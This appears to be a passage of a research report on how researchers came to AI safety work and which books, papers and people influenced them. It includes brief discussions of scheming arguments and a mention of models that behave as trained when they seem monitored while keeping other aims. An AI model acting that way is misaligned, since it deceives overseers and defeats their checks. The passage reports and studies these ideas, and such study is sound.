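Turner's case is the best documented, because he wrote about it as it happened. He began a doctorate in Oregon in autumn 2016. Some months later he came across *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction in which Yudkowsky teaches his ideas about clear thinking. Turner then read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's early essays, followed by other writing on alignment.

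In early 2018, writing online as TurnTrout, he described his path in *Interpersonal Approaches for X-Risk Education*. He wrote that he had already thought of alignment as a serious problem, but realised that it was "basically The Problem" only after getting through *Superintelligence*. He was in the second year of his doctorate and wondered whether it was too late to learn the mathematics.

Turner wrote in the comments that he had read several popular explanations of AI risk before *Superintelligence*, but none had made him feel that he personally had to act. He said much of the book's value came from having to consider the problem seriously for a long time. He doubted that someone could pick it up with no preparation and reach the same state of mind. He thought that a year earlier he would have got stuck on all the words he didn't know.

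Oliver Habryka, who helped run LessWrong, replied that this path seemed typical of many of the most promising people who had started on alignment in the previous five years. He preferred to give newcomers Yudkowsky's fiction and essays before anything about AI, because he thought a shared way of reasoning mattered more than knowledge of the particular problem. Another commenter disagreed, having found that the fan fiction put many people off, and would just send them to *Superintelligence*.

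Turner recalled that the two professors interested in AI whom he spoke to at his university both dismissed alignment work. He said he didn't remember much formal mathematics or computer science, so he worked through MIRI's recommended reading list. The index of his posts, which he wrote under the name TurnTrout, includes notes on textbooks about linear algebra, analysis, statistics and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

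He found something to work on in an agenda paper. He wanted a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, and had to submit a research proposal, but he had not yet read any results in AI safety. He opened *Concrete Problems*, chose the problem that interested him most and had an idea after about 20 minutes of thought. He suspected that the idea was either old or wrong, so he looked for flaws in it and wrote code to test it, and the experiments supported it.

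Around the same time, Anna Salamon, who ran workshops on reasoning in Berkeley, asked Turner why he was still working on molecules, the subject of his doctoral research, and he had no good answer. His adviser thought safety measures for advanced systems were unimportant, and Turner could have lost his funding by changing topic. He later recalled deciding he would rather face expulsion than miss the internship. He went to Berkeley that summer and found a new adviser.

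Turner had heard of the problem and believed in it before he opened *Superintelligence*. The book made him want to change his work, and *Concrete Problems* and Salamon's question helped him do it. If a survey had asked him to name one influence, he might well have written "*Superintelligence*".

### Why Turner later rejected many of the arguments

Turner spent much of his doctorate on impact measures, a family of methods that includes the side-effect penalty in *Concrete Problems*, and on instrumental convergence. He set out to prove mathematically what Bostrom had argued in words, and published theorems on when agents that choose the best policy for their reward will tend to seek power.

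In 2022, the year he finished, Turner wrote that he should have stopped working on both topics much earlier. He thought he had deferred too much to prominent people in the field. When a high-status writer's comment confused him, he used to assume he was misreading it. A conversation with another researcher, Quintin Pope, had started him thinking again. Pope asked why neuroscientists, who know where the brain's reward centres are, don't wire electrodes into their own. People learn from reward, but most don't want to seize control of it.

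In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) applied this criticism to *Superintelligence*, the book that had helped to recruit him. He called one passage "nonsense". In it, Bostrom writes that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal, and he considers the method unpromising because a clever enough system would tend to take over the signal.

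His objection concerns what reward does during training. In one common family of methods, the change after each action is roughly:

change in the network = step size × advantage × direction that makes the action more likely

The advantage is how much better the result was than the average result in that situation. Suppose a robot averages 8 points in some situation and one of its actions earns 10. The advantage is +2, and training makes that action more likely. If the action had earned 5, the advantage would have been −3 and training would have made it less likely. The points determine how strongly training reinforces or weakens a behaviour. Nothing in the formula requires the trained robot to know about the points or want them. It might come to want them anyway, but researchers would need evidence from trained systems to show that.

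Turner said the best opposing argument he knew was that human brains also learn from reward, and people often care about something close to it. He added that Bostrom had dismissed what Turner considered the best tools available for aligning AI, the family of methods that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A critic replied that Bostrom meant a system that keeps learning while it acts and pursues long-term consequences. The chatbots Turner emphasised were not obviously like that. If the critic is right, Turner showed that the passage poorly describes how companies trained chatbots, but not that it is wrong about the systems Bostrom meant.

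Turner mainly criticized a later argument about scheming, which means pretending to share people's goals in order to gain power. According to that argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well in training, whereas an honest system needs fairly specific goals. On this view, schemers outnumber honest systems among the possible results of training, so training will probably produce a schemer.

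Turner answered with an example from arithmetic. Researchers trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs, and the network saw only 992. Functions that get those 992 right could give any answers to the others, so almost all of them are useless at addition. Such networks do learn to add, though anyone who only counted the possible functions would expect them to fail on new problems. Training favours some functions over others, and the same could be true of honest systems and schemers.

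Turner acknowledged that this removes one reason to expect scheming but doesn't show that scheming can't happen. He also excluded systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. That exception matters more now that companies train their leading models to work as agents.

Turner stayed in the field. His remaining worries in 2024 included people instructing AI agents to carry out very large projects, misuse by governments, and competitive pressure to hand economic decisions to machines. In *A Simple Explanation of AGI Risk* (2025), a talk he gave at his old college while working on alignment at Google DeepMind, he put the chance of human extinction from artificial general intelligence at 10 percent or more, a figure he described as a gut feeling. He also doubted that getting an AI to prioritise the intended goals was a hard problem in computer science, a change from his views when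 he wrote the 2018 post as a student.

The book helped bring Turner into the field, and he has stayed for years after rejecting part of its argument. He estimated that the mistake about reward had misdirected thousands of hours of his work. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* suggests that the problem is wider. Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, supported the growth of AI safety but thought that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given how many people had changed careers because of them.

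### Three course participants with ML backgrounds

Everyone described so far read their book before becoming an ML researcher or while still a student. In 2022 Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist in Finland who had struggled to form an opinion on AI risk, looked for people who had instead moved from ML into AI safety. She found them through the chat channel of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course she was taking, and asked what had originally convinced them.

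Three people who met her criteria answered. They had first heard of AI safety from 80,000 Hours or LessWrong, but all three said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply. Their answers are the best evidence in these accounts that the book can persuade people who already know ML.

Hyvärinen had written to five people, and four answered. She left out one of the four answers because she understood that the person's interest in AI safety had come before ML. That person later commented on her post. They had studied computer science and a little academic AI beforehand, and had read *Superintelligence* and liked it but had not named it as an influence. Hyvärinen replied that she might have counted them too if she had known all the facts, which could have made the result three out of four.

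Even three out of three is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only half of all people who move from ML into AI safety would credit the book, three chosen at random would still all name it one time in eight. Hyvärinen's three weren't chosen at random, since they had signed up for a course on the subject and then answered a stranger's message. They may also have been industry practitioners, because she asked about data science as well as ML. She called the sample very anecdotal and didn't report whether any of the three later changed their work.

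### *Human Compatible*

Russell hoped that *Human Compatible* would convince AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions, and he seems well placed to persuade them. People on Hyvärinen's course channel recommended one of his podcast interviews to her. But it is hard to find published accounts by ML researchers who credit the book or his talks with a career change. The closest are statements by famous scientists who changed their opinions.

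Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on reasoning under uncertainty, wrote in an endorsement that the book "made me a convert to Russell's concerns". He contrasted Russell, a leading authority on AI, with "outside alarmists and futurists". Pearl was already an eminent AI researcher, so this is a rare case of a book persuading someone inside the field. But he was writing to recommend the book, and he didn't mention any change in his research.

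Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner and a pioneer of deep learning, endorsed the book as essential reading. Four years later, Bengio (2023) wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that reading and evaluating the book before publication had made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument intellectually but carried on with the same research.

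Bengio said he did not act on the book because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected great social benefits to come first. He also assumed that human-level AI would be quite different from the methods of the time, making it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. He was glad that other people studied AI safety while he tried to give neural networks the ability to reason.

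Bengio changed his mind after using ChatGPT. At first he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more and more. GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning, apparently without any fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He also started to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

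Russell's book informed Bengio, but he changed direction only when he saw ChatGPT do things he had thought were decades away. His account is unusually credible because he had publicly praised the book and had no obvious reason to understate its effect. The book may still have prepared him, since he already knew its argument when ChatGPT appeared. He doesn't say whether he would have reacted differently without the book.

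Other readers of *Human Compatible* had less at stake. One wrote in March 2025 that the book had started them thinking about AI safety around 2020, although they couldn't then see how a program that played chess or Go might lead to a general thinker. They had found the book through a review in Slate Star Codex, which called it important partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety was worth writing books about. If the reviewer was right, the book could have helped the field's reputation among ML researchers who never read it and so would have no reason to mention it when describing how they entered the field.

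Turner also reviewed the book, after two summers at Russell's centre. He expected it to help AI professionals understand the main arguments and called it a key tool for outreach. He was already working on alignment, so he was predicting the book's effect on other readers.

### How many were already in ML

| Reader | Book | Training at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez | *Superintelligence* | Undergraduate in computer science | Internship at an AI institute, doctorate, Anthropic |
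| Hobbhahn | *Superintelligence* | First week of a cognitive science degree | Two ML degrees begun, then Apollo Research |
| Turner | *Superintelligence* | Second year of a doctorate, working on molecules | Doctorate on alignment, Google DeepMind |
| Harvard student | *The Precipice* | First-year undergraduate | Student AI safety group, OpenAI |
| Kidd | *The Precipice* | Doctorate in physics | Leadership of MATS |
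| Three course participants | *Superintelligence* | Background in ML or data science | A course on AI safety |
| Pearl | *Human Compatible* | Eminent AI researcher | Said he shared Russell's concerns |
| Bengio | *Human Compatible* | Eminent ML researcher | No change of research until after ChatGPT |

Five of these readers went on to careers in AI safety. None was already an ML researcher, though Turner came closest. Hobbhahn is the only one who clearly took up ML because of worry about AI, though Turner also studied reinforcement learning after reading the book, and Perez went from computer science to an ML laboratory. The only evidence that a book can move someone out of ordinary ML research comes from Hyvärinen's three anonymous participants.

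Stuart Armstrong, who came to alignment from mathematics, assumed the same order when another mathematician asked him how to get into the field. His reading list began with *Superintelligence*, followed by a standard textbook on reinforcement learning to show what ML researchers do day to day.

Who received the books may partly explain why few established ML researchers credit one. Student groups give copies to first-year undergraduates, who have few commitments and can still choose a subject. A professor who found Bostrom's book equally convincing would have to redirect a laboratory, its grants and several students' theses. No one seems to have counted the students who got the same book in the same week as Hobbhahn and never finished it.

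Memory is another difficulty. Hobbhahn's story appeared about ten years after he got his book, in a paragraph someone else wrote. Turner wrote his own account while he was still deciding what to do, and he mentions the fan fiction, the essays and his doubts about whether the book would have worked on its own.

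## Researchers who credit an agenda paper or online writing

Few researchers say an agenda paper brought them into AI safety. More often, a paper gave them a first project when they already cared about the problem, as *Concrete Problems* did for Turner. Researchers tend to describe finding online writing earlier, some while they were still at school.

### Starting from a technical paper

The clearest account that credits an agenda paper comes from Eddy, in *AI Safety Digest*, a blog about learning to do safety research. Eddy, a computer science undergraduate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, first heard of AI safety in a video by the YouTuber Robert Miles explaining *Concrete Problems*. The problems looked like research that even a beginner could take up, and Eddy began to think about building small simulated environments to see the failures firsthand. In 2025 Eddy still called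 the paper "the spark". Amodei and his colleagues had written it for trained ML researchers, but Eddy found it through a popular video with jokes in it, and the paper may not have had the same effect without the jokes.

Eddy now finds parts of the paper dated because it equates getting the reward right with getting the system right. Researchers have since found models that behave as trained when their input suggests they are being monitored, but that keep other aims. Eddy argues that the paper's influence probably delayed work on such problems. Turner likewise came to regret the time he spent on side effects, the problem he picked from *Concrete Problems*. So an agenda paper can also misdirect its readers, even those who accept nothing in it about superintelligence.

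Two accounts of Perez's route into AI safety differ. In the 80,000 Hours profile, he read *Superintelligence* as an undergraduate and found the idea of debate inspiring before he started his doctorate. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a forum post based on conversations with eleven researchers, reports that he turned to ML because 80,000 Hours suggested that it could do good, then moved towards safety during his doctorate, particularly after reading the paper *AI Safety via Debate*. The post doesn't mention Bostrom in his case. The accounts could both be true, but a survey would credit a popular book if it relied on the profile and a technical paper if it relied on the post.

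### The case for leaving out superintelligence

*The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a 2018 post on a personal website, explains why technical papers might persuade ML researchers where philosophers had failed. The blogger had read a newspaper report of a quarrel about superintelligence. In it, Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute, an AI lab, said the people on Elon Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers. He said the worry was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

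The blogger thought that ML researchers see themselves strongly as scientists and are likely to scoff when a philosopher calls their science dangerous, but that they would readily admit that nobody understands well why deep learning works. ML systems were also making more and more decisions that affect people's lives. The blogger concluded that researchers could see the need for safety work without getting into the "philosophical and existential weeds". The blogger recommended five publications, starting with *Concrete Problems* and then the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. The list also included *AI Safety via Debate*, the paper that influenced Perez.

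The blogger is predicting what would persuade ML researchers, and doesn't name anyone who had been persuaded. Three people who were doing this kind of research in 2018 gave long interviews that year about how they came to it, and none of them credited an agenda paper.

### Leike, Olsson and Ziegler

In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, probably the most influential of the three, names no text that convinced him to work on AI safety. His main reason for working on it is that a powerful system may optimise what its designers specified rather than what they wanted. He studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, did a doctorate in ML in Australia, and spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind's safety team.

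Leike went to the Future of Humanity Institute to do theory, which had been the focus of his doctorate. By 2018 he thought experiments were more valuable, because few people had tried them on safety problems and they seemed an easier way to make progress. He told Wiblin and Harris that anyone who can do ML research already has the skills for safety research, because both involve the same kind of question and tools.

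Leike used this message, which is very close to Amodei's, to recruit. He said DeepMind was struggling to find people with both the training and the enthusiasm for safety. *Concrete Problems* had been out for almost two years by then. It may well have interested some ML researchers, but evidently not enough to fill the posts on one small team.

Catherine Olsson came to the field mainly through a job. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she says she was unhappy in a computational neuroscience doctorate, which she found solitary and slow. She wrote to Greg Brockman, whom she knew slightly, to ask about work at OpenAI. Deep learning was on the rise and offered prestige and good pay. She also had many friends who worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she wanted to go where people were discussing those effects and "see what's up".

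At OpenAI, Olsson noticed how few people were thinking seriously about the long term, and she became more worried. By 2018 she was at Google Brain, working on ways to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. She told listeners who had come to the subject through *Superintelligence* that its abstractions were far from the actual work. She advised them to take the smallest practical step towards ML they could. She had seen people freeze when faced with reading lists that began with a dozen books.

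Daniel Ziegler credits effective altruism. He had been hearing more and more about AI safety, and near the end of a computer science degree he looked for work that would make a difference. He started an ML doctorate at Stanford and went on leave after two weeks. He had little background in ML, and he could think of small projects that "rhymed with AI safety" but didn't believe any would matter much.

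Ziegler solved his problem by looking at what different groups were doing rather than by reading an agenda paper, although such papers are meant to help people in his position. He decided that OpenAI's safety team had the most promising approach and spent six weeks preparing for its interview. With a housemate, he worked through a list of about 50 ordinary ML papers on deep reinforcement learning, which a member of the safety team had compiled. They read one or two a day and reproduced a handful.

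### How an agenda reaches people who never mention it

Ziegler said he could "piggyback on other people's thinking" by joining a team that already had a research agenda. Olsson called it Dario's team, after Amodei. It was working on the scalable oversight problem from *Concrete Problems*, which is how people can supervise systems whose behaviour they cannot fully check. Ziegler would still say "effective altruism" brought him into the field, but he might have found nothing to join if Amodei and Christiano had never set out a programme that engineers could help with.

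Leike's interview may show a similar influence on vocabulary. When Wiblin asked what else needed solving, Leike mentioned exploring safely, avoiding unnecessary side effects, coping with inputs unlike those seen in training, and getting by with less human feedback. These match four of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, though he didn't mention the paper. He could have arrived at the list independently, since several of the problems predate the paper.

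Turner's case is firmer because two accounts of it exist. *How to become an AI safety researcher* covers his reading, his mathematics and his internship but leaves out *Concrete Problems*. Only his own 2018 post records that his research proposal came from that paper. Short career summaries written later are more likely to include the book that changed someone's mind than the paper that gave them a research topic.

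An agenda can also spread through software. On the day *Concrete Problems* came out, OpenAI reported that people were already building some of its problems into OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments for testing reinforcement learning. A student could then work on one of the problems without reading the paper.

### From *Concrete Problems* to later research

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, which DeepMind researchers released in 2017 with Leike as first author, builds directly on *Concrete Problems*. In a 2022 outline, also called *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a presenter describes the 2017 work as a response to *Concrete Problems* and compares it to ImageNet, a shared set of labelled pictures that helped researchers measure progress in image recognition. Each test takes place on a grid of at most 10 by 10 squares, where an agent can move left, right, up or down.

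The agent learns from a reward it can see, but the researchers judge it by a second score hidden from it. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for reaching the exit and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes 5 steps but breaks a vase, while the long route takes 7 and breaks nothing. The hidden score also subtracts 10 for a broken vase.

| Route | Reward the agent sees | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
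| Short, breaks the vase | 50 − 5 = 45 | 45 − 10 = 35 |
| Long, leaves the vase alone | 50 − 7 = 43 | 43 |

An agent that learns well will take the short route, and the gap between 45 and 35 measures the failure. Laboratories could therefore compare their results on the vase problem. A researcher could cheat by adding the vase penalty to the visible reward, so a good result is informative only if the method wasn't written for that particular room.

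Scalable oversight led to more important work. In the 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others, a person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward predictor learns to give each clip a score that fits the person's choices:

chance that the person prefers clip A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predictor gives a probability of about 73 percent that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot to earn high scores. After a few hundred comparisons, the researchers had taught a simple one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code.

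Leike also described how the method failed when people stopped giving feedback while the robot was still learning. The robot drifted into movements that the predictor had never seen, the predictor scored them confidently but wrongly, and the robot learned to do strange things. The researchers had started from the oversight problem and run into distributional shift, another of the five problems.

Ziegler joined this line of work in 2018 and was first author of the 2019 paper in which OpenAI applied the method to language models. He is a good example of someone who moved into safety and took up a problem from the agenda. The founders of this research are weaker evidence that the agenda recruited anyone, because Christiano and Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems* and Leike already worked on safety. They might have done the same experiments if the paper had never been published.

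Work on fooling image classifiers shows how researchers can advance safety without caring about it. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that this area had a paradigm, meaning a set of questions and tools, and a community that agrees on what counts as progress. Many researchers were already working this way, and an early doctoral student could join them. Olsson hoped the work would help make powerful future systems reliable, but others could publish the same kind of paper because they enjoyed the puzzle or wanted to protect a product from hackers.

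She also doubted that the usual setup, in which an attacker changes every pixel slightly, matched any realistic threat. A field with a clear measure of progress can keep improving its results after the measure has stopped reflecting the original worry. By 2025, Google Scholar counted more than 3,600 citations of *Concrete Problems*. They show that the paper gave ML researchers a respectable way to refer to safety, but citing a paper takes little effort, and nobody seems to have checked how many of the researchers who cited it changed their work because of it.

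### Later agendas and the people who wrote them

Laboratories have since become much more open about superintelligence. In 2023, OpenAI put it in the name of a new group, the Superalignment team. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Amodei had left superintelligence out of *Concrete Problems* seven years earlier so as not to put off ML researchers, but Leike and his co-lead Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher, expected a plan devoted to it to attract top people.

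OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, but Leike continued the same kind of work. MATS's *Jan Leike* lists him as co-leader of the Alignment Science team at Anthropic.

Government bodies and institutes now draw on agendas with many more authors, such as the Singapore Consensus, which sets out global research priorities for AI safety. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote it, didn't enter the field through an agenda. As a student he belonged to an effective altruism group, read *Superintelligence*, and switched from biology and bioinformatics to statistics and ML. Dan Hendrycks, who was lead author on *Unsolved Problems*, chose AI over a career in quantitative trading after someone suggested it in his first year at university. A philosophy book on how much morality demands of people had already persuaded him to work exceptionally hard.

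Hendrycks focused on deep learning when most of the safety community preferred reinforcement learning. When he later wrote an agenda, he was partly asking others to join work he had already chosen. Leike had done the same in 2018, when he and his co-authors published a research direction built on learned rewards. These researchers knew from experience what an ML researcher could work on, but most of them had become interested for other reasons.

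### Accounts that begin online

Kidd is one of the few who have ranked their influences. His list is in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, the 2026 collection that also contains Hobbhahn's story. He ranks his university's effective altruism group first, because it introduced him to AI safety and to people who shared his values. *The Precipice* is second, because it convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk and that he should work on it right away. A workshop in Berkeley is third, and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he read at school and which led him to LessWrong, is fourth.

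Next on the list is an online reading group, where Kidd studied the ideas of Christiano and two other alignment writers, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth. At school, he had found an idea he calls heroic responsibility in online writing. By the time of the reading group he was already convinced, and he learned from the reading what alignment researchers were arguing about.

Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on what happens inside neural networks, also started with the fan fiction. He read it at 14, and it led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At Cambridge he still considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. In his second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours told him on a call to gather information instead of waiting until he was sure, and put him in touch with people doing experiments at AI companies. He graduated in 2020 and nearly accepted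 a job at a trading firm, but chose a year of safety internships instead. He says the theoretical internship had little impact, but the one at DeepMind made the career feel real.

The fan fiction also started Turner towards AI safety, though it hardly mentions AI. Its readers liked its way of thinking, looked for more of it, and found a website where people were discussing AI risk. An ML researcher who doesn't enjoy the fiction or the philosophy may never come to AI safety this way.

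Others came to AI safety directly through the essays. Justin Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky on a mailing list in about 2003 and chose his university courses accordingly. Ramana Kumar discovered LessWrong when it was new and later applied to a MIRI workshop during his doctorate on proving software correct. A collaboration that began there won a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and he later joined DeepMind's safety team. William Saunders read early essays on rationality and effective altruism as a student, then learned ML in a master's degree and at Google before starting safety work.

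Ondrej Bajgar was a mathematics student when he read "The AI Revolution", a long illustrated essay on the blog Wait But Why. It convinced him that AI would be radically important, so he taught himself ML and took a research job at IBM. The essay hadn't interested him in safety, but he later became worried at the big ML conferences, where he saw the field moving fast and few people paying attention to the long-term effects. He then left for the Future of Humanity Institute.

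### What a running discussion can do

Readers who spot a gap in an argument on a forum usually get a reply, which they can't get from a book. When members of the LessWrong reading group doubted parts of *Superintelligence*, Christiano joined in with figures and his own objections. In 2026, readers of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* could also follow a disagreement about a current problem in the comments and see which points held up. One commenter suggested that perhaps half of those who started on AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. Another replied that many newcomers did useful work within a year. A third argued that most of their value would come from helping people understand the situation, not from research.

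This helps people who already take the subject seriously enough to read the comments. It can also lead readers to defer, as Turner did. An experimentalist might reasonably prefer one experimental result to forty comments.

Discussion also puts readers in touch with people in the field. When Turner was deciding whether to defy his adviser, he asked for advice on the mailing list of a rationality workshop he had attended, and safety researchers at several universities and institutes replied. Wentworth was a data scientist with a private interest in what makes something an agent. In 2018 MIRI researchers published *Embedded Agency*, an online series that closely resembled his own work. He went to MIRI's summer programme, got a grant, and later mentored Kidd at MATS. Kidd then helped to run MATS, which gave Hobbhahn time to plan Apollo Research.

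The grant-maker who compiled the stories thinks that many people engage with AI risk online in an abstract, detached way until they meet others who are changing their careers. Two Harvard students in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* fit that description. Adam Kaufman had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. Max Nadeau expected human-level AI in his lifetime but didn't know that anyone was working on making it go well. Both took up AI safety after meeting the campus safety group.

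Conversation can draw people into alignment without the website. A doctoral student in logic and philosophy of science at Irvine took up alignment because an older student in his department kept talking about it. The older student wasn't trying to recruit him and made no ethical argument, but the younger one found the problems interesting and realised that his skills might suit them. *Concrete Problems* appeals to people trained in ML in the same way.

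### First contact, conviction and first task

These interviews and collections describe twenty people who have done technical safety research or are preparing to. The twenty include Hobbhahn and the Harvard student who received *The Precipice*. One can ask where each person first learned of the problem, what convinced them to work on it and where their first research task came from.

| Source | First contact | What convinced them | First research task |
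|---|---|---|---|
| Online writing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Popular book | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Agenda paper or other technical paper | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| People, groups, events or a job | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| Unclear | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Some of the placements are debatable. This report counts Scott Emmons under books, though he credits both *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours with turning his general interest in research towards AI safety. Wentworth might count under online writing if one judges that *Embedded Agency* convinced him. But moving two or three people would not change the main pattern. Researchers usually encounter online writing first, are mostly convinced by books or other people, and get most of their first tasks from people. Only Turner and Perez took a task from a paper.

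The figures for agenda papers are low partly because of what people were asked to remember. Fourteen of the twenty got their first task from a programme, a mentor or an employer, where someone had to decide what was worth doing. In Ziegler's case, the people behind that decision also wrote *Concrete Problems*.

The choice of people matters even more. The grant-maker picked stories to show that groups and events work. All eleven researchers in *How to become an AI safety researcher* had some familiarity with effective altruism or the LessWrong community, and the interviewer warned that they were not a random sample. Neither collection was likely to include a professor who read *Unsolved Problems*, gave one of its topics to a student and never visited a forum.

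Only two of the twenty clearly turned to safety while already doing ML research. Bajgar credits what he saw at conferences. If the forum post is accurate, the other is Perez, who turned to safety because of a technical paper.

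## Researchers who read the case and were not persuaded

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, the Finnish data scientist who asked other course participants what had convinced them, was trying to make sense of her own doubts. By 2022 she had read *Concrete Problems*, *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and many blog posts, and she still didn't know whether AI risk was important. Her long post about this on a forum for effective altruists is one of the few accounts of someone with ML training reading a research agenda, books and online writing on the subject. Hyvärinen worked in industry rather than as a research scientist. She had specialised in algorithms and ML for her master's degree, finished her thesis in 2018 and then became an AI developer at a large consulting company.

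### Hyvärinen's reading

Hyvärinen's professors had taught her that the real dangers of AI were biased data, surveillance, military use and job losses. She thought that people who feared an AI uprising didn't know that AI was statistics and programming. In 2018 she joined a university effective altruism group, partly to keep seeing her friends. The next year a philosophy student told her to read *Superintelligence* and some papers by Paul Christiano. She searched for Christiano's name and found *Concrete Problems*.

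Amodei and his colleagues wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for ML researchers, but one reader with that training saw it as a superficial list of good ML practice, such as choosing a sensible reward function and using data that match the task. She assumed that companies would solve these problems for their own reasons, and she decided that the paper was "obviously philosophy and not science since there was no math". She may have read it quickly, because she remembers it stressing interpretability, which is not one of its five problems. Still, Amodei had kept the tone modest to avoid putting ML researchers off, and this reader finished the paper with no idea why anyone had written it.

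She borrowed *Superintelligence* that summer but soon stopped reading it. For the next two years she told people that she hadn't read enough to have an opinion. She also had a theory that effective altruists used "AI" to mean something different from what it meant at her work. Systems at work needed training data and often failed, while the ones effective altruists talked about were limited only by computing power. She dropped the theory when she saw an advertisement for an AI safety bootcamp that taught what she did every day.

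When Hyvärinen finished *Superintelligence* in 2021, she took AI risk "way less seriously" than before. Bostrom discusses giving an AI good values by having it estimate what superintelligences built by aliens elsewhere in the multiverse would want. He calls one version, which involves simulating all of physics, more easily implementable than the ideal one, but she didn't think it sounded implementable at all. The alien proposal made it hard for her to take the more sensible chapters seriously, though Bostrom's main argument doesn't depend on it. She also thought he saw essentially no limits to technology, and noticed variables he never defined. She did think he explained well why the first solutions people suggest would fail.

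She liked *Human Compatible* much better, because the equations were real mathematics, the examples came from present-day systems, and Russell didn't try to frighten her with huge numbers. She concluded that AI safety was "not some random nonsense", but still very far from relevant to any method she knew.

A friend of hers, an algorithms researcher, read the same two books on her recommendation. He found *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts", especially a passage about using lie detection to stop people building superintelligent AI in their basements. He thought Russell was "clearly not a madman", and Russell's standing had led both readers to consider his argument. But the friend couldn't tell why Russell was worried when the ML professor at their own university wasn't, and he decided to stay out of the subject.

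Hyvärinen did change some of her views. Her university's popular online course told students that a superintelligence would realise nobody wants a planet covered in paper clip factories. She could now explain why that was not reassuring. A system that is very good at pursuing some other goal won't automatically pick up human values. But she couldn't think about anything between her daily work and Bostrom's far future, because she didn't know which limits of present-day ML would still apply.

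She also had reasons to avoid a conclusion. If AI risk turned out not to matter, a movement she loved would have made an enormous mistake, and she might have to leave it. So it is hard to say how much of her indecision came from the texts.

Richard Ngo, who designed the course she took, commented that he found neither book very persuasive. He thought *Superintelligence* had too little about ML for the size of its claims, and *Human Compatible* spent only a couple of pages on the core of the problem. He was an alignment researcher, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain her reaction.

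### Distance from working systems

Neil Lawrence, who has worked on ML models for more than 25 years according to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics The Atomic Human*, had made the same complaint about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* years earlier. In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a review on his blog, he noted that the book ignores data, although deep learning had succeeded because of more data and more computing power. He was worried about AI himself, but because companies could already predict people's behaviour from their personal data, without any superintelligence.

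Lawrence suspected that Bostrom's emphasis on "final goals" came from a lack of experience with deployed systems. Most ML systems have an objective function, a formula that scores their output during training, but it usually covers a narrow task such as classification. People balance many conflicting goals, and Lawrence argued that a machine with one simple goal would be worse at this, so it wouldn't be superintelligent by Bostrom's own definition. Bostrom could answer that a machine might understand people's goals perfectly, and predict how people balance them, without sharing any.

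Lawrence also thought Bostrom mishandled uncertainty. In one of the book's examples, an AI told to make a million paper clips never stops, because it can't be completely sure it has counted correctly. Lawrence replied that when the outcome is uncertain, an intelligent system will often do nothing. Errors in any forecast grow with time, and beyond some point extra computing power doesn't help. The off-switch game supports him when a robot is unsure what people want. But Bostrom's machine is unsure only about the count, and it has no reason to stop checking unless checking requires giving up something it values.

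A more unusual objection concerned communication. Lawrence compared how fast a system computes with how fast it can share the results:

- A computer that does 10 billion calculations a second and sends 1 billion bits a second does 10 calculations for each bit.
- A brain that does 10^15 calculations a second and communicates 100 bits a second does 10 trillion for each bit.

The figure for the brain is a rough guess. Lawrence argued that people's social and emotional intelligence may have developed because they can communicate so little of their thinking, so a machine without that limit might never outperform people at everything. Even if he is right, Bostrom's scenario is no safer, since a machine could be dangerous through skill at planning and technology alone. The Future of Humanity Institute invited him to discuss the review at a seminar.

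### Ernest Davis on power and ethics

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book soon after it came out. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), he praised the opening chapters as the best survey of their subject he had seen, but criticized the chapters on danger and strategy.

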